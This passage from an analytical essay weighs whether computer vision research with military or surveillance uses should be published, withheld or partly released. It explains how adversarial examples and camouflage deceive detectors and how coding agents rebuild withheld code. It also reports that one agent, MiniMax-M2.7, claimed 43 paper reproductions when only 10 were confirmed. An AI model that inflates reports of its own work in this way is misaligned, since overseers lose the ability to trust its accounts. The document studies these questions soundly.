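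Much of the gap between 5.5 and 90 per cent consists of general-purpose research, such as object detection, which Acharya and colleagues mostly left out. The lower figure better reflects what researchers say they are working on, but it understates what surveillance gains from the field, because general methods help there too. Acharya and colleagues cite a leading 2019 paper on re-identification whose results suggested that general improvements in training had contributed more than methods designed for the task.

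When a patent cites a paper, somebody thought the paper was relevant, and inventors often describe in the patent what they hope to do. But inventors also cite papers as background, or to explain how their own idea differs, and many patents never become products. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Wake up call for AI* (2025), carefully states that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies. The study probably also missed some surveillance uses, because the citation data left out about a fifth of the true links between papers and patents, and a police force can use published code without patenting anything.

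Trinity College Dublin lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top producers of research linked to surveillance patents. These three publish so much computer vision research that they would probably also lead a list for medical patents.

### Who sponsors the conferences

Garcia and Katirai examined sponsorship rather than citations. They collected the sponsors of 36 meetings of the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and kept 469 companies and research institutes after removing universities, publishers and similar organisations. They then searched the sponsors' websites, news reports and six databases for military or surveillance work. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29 per cent) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15 per cent), or 44 per cent in all. About 30 per cent of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

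The 44 per cent is a share of companies, not of money or research, so Lockheed Martin counts the same as a firm that sells mostly civilian products and has one defence customer. Military sponsorship isn't new. CVPR had few sponsors between 2009 and 2011, and more than 78 per cent of them had military ties. Surveillance companies became common among the sponsors only from about 2014, as face recognition improved.

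One case in the study is a competition at a 2020 conference, where 151 participants tried to build face-matching software that worked equally well across genders and skin colours. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, labelled the images and paid for the prizes, which were €1,000 for the winners and €500 each for the next two teams. Garcia and Katirai report that the company's main customers include the Israeli authorities and that its systems operate across the occupied Palestinian territory. According to Amnesty International, face recognition helps to control and segregate Palestinians there.

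Face recognition has tended to be less accurate for people who aren't white, so a company that monitors Arab communities has a reason to correct the bias. By 2023, according to Kalluri and colleagues, face recognition had contributed to at least four wrongful arrests in the United States, all of Black men. A fairer system would reduce such mistakes but also make it easier to track people whom earlier systems missed.

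Garcia and Katirai say the case confirms that work on fairness "can be weaponized". It shows that AnyVision had a motive and direct access to the research, but not that any competitor's method ended up in the company's products, and they acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. The evidence on the NATO-funded demining research in the same study has the same gap. Sponsorship helps investigators decide which collaborations deserve a closer look, but proving that somebody used a particular paper would take more direct evidence, such as source code, a contract or a witness.

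### Hiding on purpose

Some people try to avoid being seen or recognised. Camouflage makes a person or object blend into its surroundings, and it can fool both people and software. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer, though a human may see nothing wrong with it.

Robustness to weather and robustness to deception are different properties. To measure the former, researchers average the loss over the conditions a system is likely to meet. For the latter, they look for the worst case among all the changes an opponent could make:

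weather: average over w of L(f(x_w), y)

deception: maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the network, y is the right answer and L is the loss. The original picture is x, the same scene in weather w is x_w, and δ is a change that the opponent chooses within some limit.

A simple calculation shows how much more deliberate changes to an image can affect a detector than random ones. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and each pixel changes by 0.01. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.01. If every change pushes the total the same way, it shifts by 1, a hundred times as much. Real networks are more complicated, and nobody in the street controls every pixel of a camera's picture. But good results in fog are no evidence that a detector can withstand someone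 who has studied it.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that making systems harder to deceive can hurt the people they watch. Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. A face recognition system can't tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other. The paper quotes a 2019 DARPA statement that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived", and asks whom it should be safe from.

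The paper also describes a hypothetical arms race, which Albert and colleagues admit may sound far-fetched. Protesters cover their faces, and a government adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters try other ways of confusing the software, and the government strengthens it with published defensive tools. Eventually the government may stop relying on faces and identify people by their irises or the way they walk, which is more intrusive than the original system. Acharya and colleagues share part of the concern. They count the detection of faked faces as a surveillance task because it may stop journalists and activists from hiding their identity, although it also prevents fraud.

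Their opponents can reply that the same weakness endangers safety systems. If a pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from a police camera, it may also hide them from a forklift or self-driving car with a similar detector. A saboteur could exploit the weakness, and someone's choice of clothing might trigger it by accident. The two concerns are close enough that Evtimov's dissertation covers both the vulnerabilities of vision models in critical settings and ways to protect people from face searches.

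The conflict is less severe than it looks because a forklift only has to detect a person, while face recognition and re-identification have to establish who the person is. Researchers could therefore make person detection hard to deceive without doing the same for identification. A vehicle can also use radar or ultrasound as a backup, since these detect a person as an obstacle whatever is printed on their clothes. Robust detection would still help surveillance, though, because every tracker starts with a detector and a government can count protesters without identifying them.

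How much protection people would lose is also uncertain, because someone who evades one camera may be recognised by another or traced through their phone. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) warns that research on deceiving these systems can cause harm when the tests don't include a representative range of people. A protester who relies on a method that worked for a few volunteers in a laboratory could be arrested. Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to strengthen systems for clients who would use them against peaceful protesters, but they don't ask researchers to abandon defensive work.

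Camouflage is harder to separate from rescue work than adversarial examples are. A rescue robot has to find survivors who are camouflaged by accident, covered in grey dust and half buried in grey rubble. A network trained on many such pictures would presumably also get better at finding people who hide among ruins on purpose, whether soldiers or civilians afraid of soldiers. Detecting people without identifying them, as the forklift does, would not protect people in hiding, because detection alone puts them in danger.

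## Whether to publish or withhold, premise by premise

A network trained to find dust-covered survivors would probably also find civilians hiding from soldiers, so its developers might reasonably consider keeping it private. The argument for withholding such work has five premises:

1. It is foreseeable that someone will use the work for war or repression.
2. Publication gives those users something they would otherwise lack.
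3. Their use does more harm than good.
4. Withholding the work prevents that harm at an acceptable cost to safety.
5. The author is the right person to decide.

The argument fails if any premise is false. If the premises are independent, an author who is 80 per cent sure of each one should be only 33 per cent sure that all five are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That may still justify withholding if the harm from publishing would be very severe and waiting would do little harm.

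### Foreseeable use

Vision researchers can usually foresee some military use, because fighters have already adopted other open robotics software. Righetti and Boulanin mention Betaflight, free software for flying small drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers use in drones that crash into their targets. The Islamic State has combined commercial drones with QGround, another open program. Neither program interprets images, but the same users could easily adopt a vision module that runs on their drones.

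Foreseeing a use is easier than estimating how likely it is. Righetti and Boulanin suggest a risk matrix, in which an author scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. In their example, unlikely but severe misuse scores 3, which is medium risk in the grid but low risk in the key below it. Low-risk work may need no precautions. A detector that finds people, which a militia probably won't adopt but could use to hunt civilians, would score 3.

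Some authors make the military use obvious, as Datar and colleagues do by mentioning covert operations. But nearly every vision paper has some conceivable military use, so authors can't decide which papers to withhold just by asking whether a military use is foreseeable.

### What publication adds

A publication's marginal contribution is what it adds beyond what its users would soon have had anyway. If a user would otherwise develop or buy an equivalent in *d* months, and would need *a* months to put the published version to work, publication brings the first use forward by *d* − *a* months, or not at all if *a* is larger than *d*. For an army that paid for the research, *d* may be close to zero.

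The value of a depends on how ready the release is for misuse. Righetti and Boulanin consider the maturity of the work, the form of its release, and the skill and resources a user needs. An open code repository is easier to exploit than a compiled library with a limited interface, which is easier to exploit than a paper behind a paywall. The subject matters too. Someone could misuse an open design for a surgical robot, but flight-control software is more directly useful for causing harm, and on a larger scale.

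The work that makes software ready for misuse often also makes it useful to a fire brigade. Armed groups and fire brigades both want clear instructions, tested code and support for common cameras. Leaving the documentation unfinished slows down an armed group, but it also slows down every rescue team without a programmer.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than those who want to prevent misuse. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. Publication helps them most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it themselves. Defenders can benefit too, but only if a countermeasure exists and they can get it to the people who need it.

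Computer security researchers often publish software flaws because the manufacturer can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume disclosure will favour defenders in their field too. In machine vision, if someone publishes a pattern that hides its wearer from a forklift's detector, the manufacturer can retrain the detector. But no software update can protect a family hiding from soldiers who use a published detector for finding half-buried people.

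A large army with its own laboratories is probably too advanced to gain much from most published vision research, and a militia without programmers can't use a theoretical paper. Ukraine's small robot companies and better-organised armed groups may well be skilled enough to use the research and still benefit from it. Releasing code and weights makes the work usable sooner and by less skilled groups.

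### Coding agents and withheld code

An author who publishes a method but withholds the code relies on the code being difficult to rebuild. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, have made rebuilding code much easier. In *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best one scored 21 per cent. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that its Qwen3.8-Max model scored 93 per cent in the test's Code-Dev mode. The two scores are not comparable, because that mode grades the code without requiring the agent to reproduce the paper's results.

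The Decoder (2026), an online AI news outlet, reports that Qwen3.8-Max has also replicated a whole paper, on selecting training data, without any starter code. In about five days the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six main results, then improved on the method. Anyone can download the weights, so Alibaba can't stop a particular person from using them. But the 2.4 trillion weights take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each, so a small group would need several expensive servers or a company willing to rent them out.

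Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how much success in reproducing a paper's result depends on what the original authors released. They gave four AI agents one attempt each at 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had to reproduce a chosen result by running the experiment itself, and another AI model checked the evidence.

| What the original authors released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
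|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

Withholding code therefore still made a considerable difference, at least against these agents. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best available agents would probably do better. An average attempt cost only $12, and failed attempts used 29 per cent of the computing time allowed. If each attempt has a 15 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 80 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Repeated attempts at one paper may all fail for the same reason, so the real figure is probably lower.

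The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A moderately skilled person could correct that. Hans and Bilionis (2026) made such checks compulsory in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. Their agents had to list a paper's claims, rebuild the method without the original code, and record a comparison for each claim before they could finish. In twelve runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 of the claims they had listed. But the agents also chose the standard for a match, and numerical accuracy varied between runs. The papers included well-known methods from 2016 and 2017, which the models had probably seen in training.

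Releasing a program without its source code also offers less protection than it used to. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether an agent can rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The agent also gets the documentation and some example tests, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on hidden tests. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes one that took it 14 hours and $251, compared with an estimated 2 to 17 weeks for a person. Stronger models have come out since. The tasks involved ordinary programs, such as compression tools, so the results don't show whether an agent could recover a vision network's abilities this way.

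An agent can't easily replace data from the physical world. It can write a training program for night driving, but someone still has to take a thermal camera through a dark forest. Every paper in the test by Salunkhe and colleagues came with its data or used public datasets. A team that wants to slow an armed group may therefore achieve more by withholding unusual recordings, and weights trained on them, than by withholding code.

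Withholding code may now burden careful users more than reckless ones. One of the four agents, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successful reproductions, but the checker confirmed only 10. A group that expects to lose its robots can install the rebuilt software without testing it, but a fire service has to test it first and doesn't have the original code for comparison.

### Benefits and harms of military use

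Some military uses clearly save lives. Ukraine's robots have brought back wounded soldiers over routes too dangerous for human drivers, and better vision could help soldiers distinguish an ambulance from a military truck. International law also recognises a country's right to defend itself. An author who considers only the harm that armies do will miss these points.

The case for more accurate targeting depends partly on robustness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Robustness research addresses this kind of failure. If an army will use the weapon anyway, withholding the research could mean more attacks on the wrong people.

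But a better detector may also encourage an army to attack more often. If it halves the share of attacks that hit the wrong target but the army attacks three times as often, the number that hit the wrong target rises by half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a robot on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The robot could make this mistake even if its sensors located the shots perfectly.

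A different objection applies even if the robots make no more mistakes than soldiers do. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons don't increase civilian deaths. They still expect leaders to start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die, and they warn that small clashes between major powers could escalate. A weaker country that can't inflict losses on an army of robots might turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

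This objection applies to unarmed robots too, since a supply robot also keeps soldiers out of danger and so makes a war politically easier. The size of the effect is unknown. If robots halved deaths in the average war, total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common, and the 2024 paper estimates neither the reduction in deaths nor the increase in wars. Ukraine's use of robots is little evidence either way, because Ukraine didn't choose its war.

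Among other measures, the same paper recommends that major powers keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. This would deliberately leave soldiers in danger so that governments have a reason to avoid war. It might be justified for a country considering an invasion, but is much harder to defend for one that has been invaded. Open publication gives both countries the same access.

The balance also depends on what the research does. Software that steers a robot around rocks can help it deliver food, evacuate casualties or carry a gun, and it is uncertain whether the software's military use is harmful overall. Software that recognises the same person across a city's cameras, or picks out people hiding in ruins, gives a repressive government more direct help. Forge's view that all weapons innovation is bad would settle whether to publish research on weapons, but not research on an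 unarmed robot that carries a stretcher.

### The cost of a delay

Withholding research usually only delays its use, because someone else will eventually produce an equivalent. The delay postpones the safety benefits along with the harm. In an invented example, a university has software that finds people in smoke and rubble, and three organisations would use it.

| | Fire service | Large army | Armed group |
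|---|---|---|---|
| Months until it has an equivalent anyway (d) | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| Months needed to put the released software to work (a) | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Months gained if the university releases it now (d − a) | 30 | 3 | 26 |
| Effect of each month of use | 2 lives saved | 3 lives lost | 1 life lost |

If the university waits n months, each organisation loses n months of use, up to the most it could have gained from an immediate release. With a 12-month delay, the fire service and the armed group each lose 12 months, but the army loses only 3, because after that it has its own version.

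| Delay | Lives the fire service doesn't save | Deaths avoided, army | Deaths avoided, armed group | Net lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | 24 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| 24 months | 48 | 9 | 24 | −15 |

In this example, a short delay saves lives overall, but a long one leads to more deaths. After three months the army no longer needs the software, and each further month of delay leads to two deaths and prevents one. If the armed group would kill three people a month instead of one, a 12-month delay would save 21 lives overall. If the army would use the software to rescue its wounded, saving three lives a month instead of taking three, the same delay would lead to 21 more deaths overall.

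The result therefore depends heavily on who relies on open research. A large army has other sources, so a delay rarely affects it for long. A fire service usually can't pay for a vision laboratory and may have to wait out the whole delay. An armed group may be in the same position, which is the strongest reason for withholding. Whether that is reason enough depends on how many such groups could use the software, and nobody seems to have counted them.

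The safety benefit can also be smaller than it appears. At the German chemical plant, a finished sensor module stayed out of the building because it had no radio link or sealed housing. If similar problems stopped the invented fire service from using the software for three years, it would gain nothing from an immediate release.

Coding agents change the calculation for a university that publishes its paper but withholds the code for 12 months. Suppose an agent lets the army rebuild the software and put it to use in 4 months, and the armed group in 6. Withholding the code then delays the army by one month and the group by two, which avoids five deaths. If the fire service won't trust a rebuilt version and waits for the original, it is still delayed by 12 months, and 24 lives are lost.

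Secrecy also harms safety because fewer people can find mistakes. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a major conference. They fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers (12 per cent) and found at least one false or disputed claim in 23 per cent. Some of those disputes may be the agents' own errors, since different teams often disagreed. Still, publishing a rescue system gives outsiders a chance to find its faults before a rescue team encounters them in a burning building.

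Righetti and Boulanin think closing research unilaterally or indiscriminately would be very damaging, and they describe intermediate options such as staged release and controlled access. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also oppose restrictions on basic AI research in their 2024 paper. They would rather regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets than general-purpose models. This approach would leave most terrain and fog research open, though a dataset of camouflaged soldiers might be restricted.

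### Complicity

An author may want to withhold a paper even if doing so changes nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and probably push the research further. If only consequences matter, it seems George should accept, but many people think he may refuse because the job would require him to do something he believes is wrong.

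A vision researcher's connection to a later attack is usually weaker than George's. George would know what his employer wanted, while a researcher who publishes a paper on fog may never learn that an army has read it. Taking military money, adapting a detector to find soldiers, and advising on its use all strengthen the connection. Worries about complicity are therefore a better reason to refuse such work than to withhold an ordinary paper.

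Research institutions have often refused to do military research. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes several such commitments. The Science Council of Japan vowed in 1950 never to do research for war, and reaffirmed this in 1967 and 2017. The convention that governs CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, excludes work for military requirements. It also requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, which means armies can read them too.

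Altmann and colleagues likewise want civilian science to be open to the whole world, and they object to European sanctions that have shut out researchers from Russian institutions since the invasion of Ukraine. Someone who shares their position would turn down a defence contract but still publish the terrain software, which an army could then use.

### Who should decide

Authors know what their software can do, but they may know little about armies or about the people a system could harm. A robotics researcher, for example, may overestimate how easily a militia could use a research prototype, and may never have thought about what a people-finding drone would mean to a refugee. Righetti and Boulanin recommend that people with different interests and knowledge take part in the assessment and explain their reasons publicly.

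Independent decisions cause a further problem when several teams have the same result, because the most optimistic team in effect decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten teams have built similar detectors, publication would do more harm than good, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of realising this. The chance that at least one team publishes is then 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one publication is enough to make the detector public.

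If the teams decided by majority vote instead, at least six would have to be wrong to reach the wrong decision, which would happen only about once in 7,000 cases if their mistakes were independent. But researchers share assumptions and read the same papers, so their mistakes would coincide much more often. Giving every team a veto would cause the opposite problem. If publication were beneficial and each team had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 65 per cent of the time.

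The unilateralist's curse gives an author a reason to find out what other teams have decided. If several have the same result and have kept quiet, that is some evidence against publishing. But an author often doesn't know the other teams exist. The teams may also disagree about values, such as whether self-defence justifies building weapons, and pooling their estimates won't resolve that.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider what rule the whole field should follow, as well as what a single author should do. If ten teams will finish within a month of one another, each can correctly conclude that publishing its own paper makes almost no difference, so all ten publish. A common rule might have delayed the method by a year, but rescuers would also have had to wait a year longer for it.

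The best-known individual decision in computer vision is Joseph Redmon's decision to leave the field. With colleagues at the University of Washington, he created YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. Google and the US Office of Naval Research funded his work on the third version, and the paper that introduced it includes a dark joke about what such funders might do with detectors. He announced in February 2020, during an online argument about whether authors should have to describe the social effects of their research, that he had quit. He had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

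Some researchers admired the decision. Others replied that the work would continue without him, and that the field would lose someone who cared about its effects. In April 2020 another team, including a developer who had maintained a version of his code, published YOLOv4, and researchers were still comparing newer versions of YOLO in 2026. Redmon's earlier software remained free for anyone to use. His departure probably delayed armies by a few weeks at most, but it ended his own part in the work and made other researchers discuss whether they should continue.

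Collective pressure on an institution can get a clearer response. In 2018, AI researchers from 30 countries threatened a boycott in protest against a centre for military AI at KAIST, a South Korean university, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They called it off after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. This was a limited success, because the promise left room for other military research.

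Surveys suggest that researchers object to some kinds of military work more than others. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, especially logistics. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked 160 AI professionals in American industry about projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral, and more were willing to help when a project had a humanitarian purpose. Researchers would presumably support a robot that carries stretchers far more than one that selects targets.

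Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and opinions may have changed since. Company managers may also think differently from researchers. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer, despite its cumbersome contracts. But people who choose to discuss defence contracts may be unusually interested in them.

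Authors often control only part of the decision. Altmann and colleagues report that the European Commission and the German research ministry have both proposed closer links between civilian and military research. In June 2024, the management of DESY, a German physics laboratory, opened a discussion about whether to permit military research, and opponents started a petition. A researcher there could decline a particular project but might have little influence over what colleagues do with the same equipment. Most researchers also don't seem to want authors to decide alone. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication.

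## Partial release, licences, pledges and export controls

Researchers can release only part of their work. A team with a new detector could publish the method but withhold the weights, give the weights only to fire services, or release a weaker version to everyone. Righetti and Boulanin describe openness as a continuum and complain that roboticists get little guidance on how open to be. Two preprint servers for biology and medicine screen submissions for material that could threaten public health. The server where most roboticists post their papers has no comparable check, and authors have little incentive to assess the risk before they upload code.

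### The roadmap for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin propose changes in education, incentives, moderation and red lines. Teachers would discuss dual-use risks while explaining how to design a particular robot, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. Funders could require a risk assessment, journals could review it like any other part of a paper, and professional societies could give awards for good assessments. Awards would be the easiest to start, since they don't require the whole field to agree on a standard.

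Under a moderation system, professional societies would sort research by level of risk. Low-risk work would face no checks, medium-risk work some, and high-risk work further precautions. Mainstream conferences and journals would reject work with an unacceptable risk. Righetti and Boulanin warn that laboratories, companies or governments could abuse such a system to close off their research, so it would need clear rules. Rescue engineers and refugees might well disagree about which level a detector for half-buried people belongs in.

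Red lines would rule out some uses of robots. Righetti and Boulanin expect agreement on them to be difficult, and suggest that laboratories and companies start by listing the uses of their own work they would not accept.

An author who has assessed the risk of a release can accept that risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or a government. Righetti and Boulanin list several ways to reduce the risk. The table applies these to machine vision and adds the main weakness of each.

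| Option | Applied to a vision system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing details | Publish the method without the parts most useful for doing harm | A skilled reader or a coding agent may fill the gap |
| Differential privacy | Train the network so that its weights reveal little about any one person in the pictures | Protects people in the data, not people the system later finds |
| Staged release | Publish the parts at intervals and watch for misuse | Much misuse is secret, and nobody can recall a published file |
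| Controlled access | Give the weights only to identified users who accept certain terms | A single user can leak them |
| Reduced function | Release a version with a shorter range or fewer classes | Further training may restore the missing ability |
| Technical safeguards | Prevent use outside a permitted area, or detect tampering | Works better on a finished robot than on downloaded software |
| Licence | Forbid certain uses | Offenders can ignore it |

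Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. If two training sets D and D′ differ only in one person's data, any result S of the training must satisfy

P(S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(S | D′)

where a smaller ε means better privacy. With ε = 0.1, including someone's pictures raises the probability of any result by at most about 11 per cent. This would have given some protection to the people whom cameras recorded without consent on the Duke campus. It does nothing for a person whom somebody later tracks with the finished network.

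Righetti and Boulanin support most of these options with precedents rather than measurements. For staged release, they cite OpenAI, which published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse during that period. The lack of evidence may mean that staged release worked, that the model was never dangerous, or that misuse went unnoticed. Righetti and Boulanin also want a committee to record real cases of misuse in robotics, which would help to settle such questions.

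### An open model that finds people in smoke

Suppose a university has trained a detector on thermal and colour video from firefighting exercises. It marks people in smoke up to 100 metres away. The university wants fire services to have the detector, but worries that soldiers or militias could use it to find people in hiding.

With a staged release, the university might publish the paper now, a small version of the model in six months and the full one after a year. This would delay armed groups that can't rebuild the model themselves, but it would also delay fire services. The wait is useful only if the university can notice misuse. If a militia were using the small version, and there were a 5 per cent chance each month of this becoming public, the university would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding out within six months (1 − 0.95⁶). Six months without reports of misuse would therefore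 be weak evidence that the full version was safe. The small version also has to be good enough for somebody to misuse, or the university learns nothing from releasing it first.

Righetti and Boulanin suggest controlling access by asking users to prove their identity through a trusted source and state their intended use, as companies that make synthetic genes already do. A militia would probably fail such a check unless it applied through a front organisation. But a volunteer fire brigade in a poor country might also fail if it had no official email address and nobody to vouch for it.

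Restricting the weights to approved users also becomes less effective as more users are approved. If each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak within a year is 18 per cent with 20 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Meta offered its first Llama language model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating freely about a week later. The university could make leaks much less likely by keeping the weights on its own server and letting fire services send in pictures. However, a robot in a burning building may have no connection to the server, and at the German chemical plant the crew couldn't set up Wi-Fi.

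The university could instead limit what the public version of the model can do, for instance by training it only on people less than 20 metres away. A fire service would lose little, because its robots mostly look at things a few metres away in smoke-filled rooms. A scout looking across a field would get much less help. A group with a few programmers might restore the range by retraining the model, though it would have to collect and label new pictures. The shorter range also would not protect a family hiding in a cellar, because soldiers searching a house get as close to people as firefighters do.

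| User | Staged release over a year | Controlled access | Short-range version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fire service | Waits | Gets the full model | Gets most of what it needs |
| Volunteer brigade without official papers | Waits | May get nothing | Gets most of what it needs |
| Large army | Hardly delayed, because it can build its own | Has to build its own or obtain a leaked copy | Can restore the range |
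| Armed group with a few programmers | Delayed, unless it rebuilds the model sooner | Stopped until somebody leaks the weights | Slowed down outdoors, not in buildings |
| Armed group without programmers | Delayed | Stopped until somebody leaks a version that is easy to install | Stopped outdoors, not in buildings |

The university could combine the measures by publishing the short-range version and giving the full model to a few dozen fire services. This would probably be better than any of the three measures alone if the university were mainly worried about scouts and snipers. If it were mainly worried about house searches, it would have to restrict the short-range version to selected services too, and accept that some fire brigades would have neither version.

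### Licences that forbid certain uses

Ordinary open-source licences allow any use, including military use, so the US government needed no special permission to build a military version of the Robot Operating System. Some AI developers have written licences that let anyone copy a model but ban specific uses, and that require anyone who shares the model to impose the same bans.

Righetti and Boulanin explain in IEEE Spectrum that such terms would give a developer grounds to cut off access, refuse updates, blacklist a user or go to court. In their longer article, they admit that self-imposed rules may not provide a firm legal basis for holding offenders to account. They see one advantage over national laws in that developers can apply the same terms everywhere.

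Courts have enforced other licence conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that ignoring the terms of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. That dispute was about credit for model-railway software, and no court seems to have enforced a ban on military use of a vision model. Whether copyright protects trained weights is also unsettled, since a training algorithm rather than a person produces the numbers. Even with an enforceable licence, a developer would have to find out that an army was using the model and persuade a court with jurisdiction over that army to act.

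Meta's experience with Llama suggests that a licence ban on military use can achieve little once the weights are public. Llama's terms included such a ban, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised but had no practical way to take the weights back. A few days later, it waived the ban for American national security agencies and their contractors. Righetti and Boulanin cite Llama as an open model that the Chinese and American militaries reportedly use.

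A company that sells robots has more power over how they are used, because its customers want repairs and software updates. Boston Dynamics prohibits customers from arming its robots. In 2021 an art group mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let members of the public drive it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the project publicly, but the show went ahead. The threat of losing support probably deters a building contractor with ten Spots much more than it deters an art group with one or an army that expects to lose the robot.

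### Six companies and organisations promise not to arm robots

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five others published an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the others as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said the company was worried about people who had tried to arm commercially available robots, and he called for government rules against misuse.

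In the full pledge, published in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the signatories promise not to arm their advanced mobile robots or the software that enables "advanced robotics", and not to support others in doing so. They also promise to review customers' intended applications "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. But they say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

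The pledge leaves a lot of military work open. The signatories did not promise to stop selling to armies, so a robot that carries supplies or stretchers is consistent with it. A scout robot that spots a target for an armed drone would probably be consistent with it too, since the scout itself is unarmed. The pledge also doesn't rule out projects like RELLIS-3D, the off-road dataset that the Army Research Laboratory helped to make and that researchers recorded with a Clearpath robot. The letter provides for no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't bind companies that didn't sign, such as Ghost Robotics, an American firm whose robot dogs the US military already used.

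Open Robotics is an awkward case because it maintained the Robot Operating System, which was already part of the software for the Marine Corps' missile-carrying vehicle. The exception for existing government technology may cover this use, which did not require Open Robotics' help. An organisation that gives its software to everyone can keep a promise not to arm robots even if armies use that software in armed ones.

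The clearest test involves Unitree. Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying PLA troops on an exercise, according to the Reuters report *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). In a 2023 experiment, American marines fired a rocket launcher from a small robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1.

Both cases show that the pledge failed to keep a signatory's robots from carrying weapons, but neither proves that Unitree broke it. A buyer can attach a weapon without the manufacturer's help, and a robot that sells in large numbers through dealers could reach an army without a direct sale. Unitree's Go2 cost $1,600 when it came out in 2023, and at that price a company has little reason to investigate each customer. Determining whether the pledge has had any effect would require knowing how many sales the signatories have refused because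 of it.

### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause limits the projects a university takes on, so it applies earlier than a licence or a pledge. The University of Bremen adopted the first in Germany in 1986, and about 70 German universities have followed with rules that vary in strictness. The Technical University of Darmstadt, for example, has committed to peaceful, civilian research.

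Such a clause gives staff and students grounds to object to a contract from an arms manufacturer. It is much less clear how the clause applies to research on driving in smoke or darkness. A project for a fire service could produce the same network as one for an army, so a university might turn down the army's money, do the research with civilian funds, and publish results the army can use.

That outcome isn't necessarily a failure, because the university would avoid adapting its detector to military needs and its staff wouldn't become dependent on military funding. But such outcomes make the clauses' effect on armies hard to measure. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that German universities have refused because of their clauses, or checked whether other laboratories carried them out instead.

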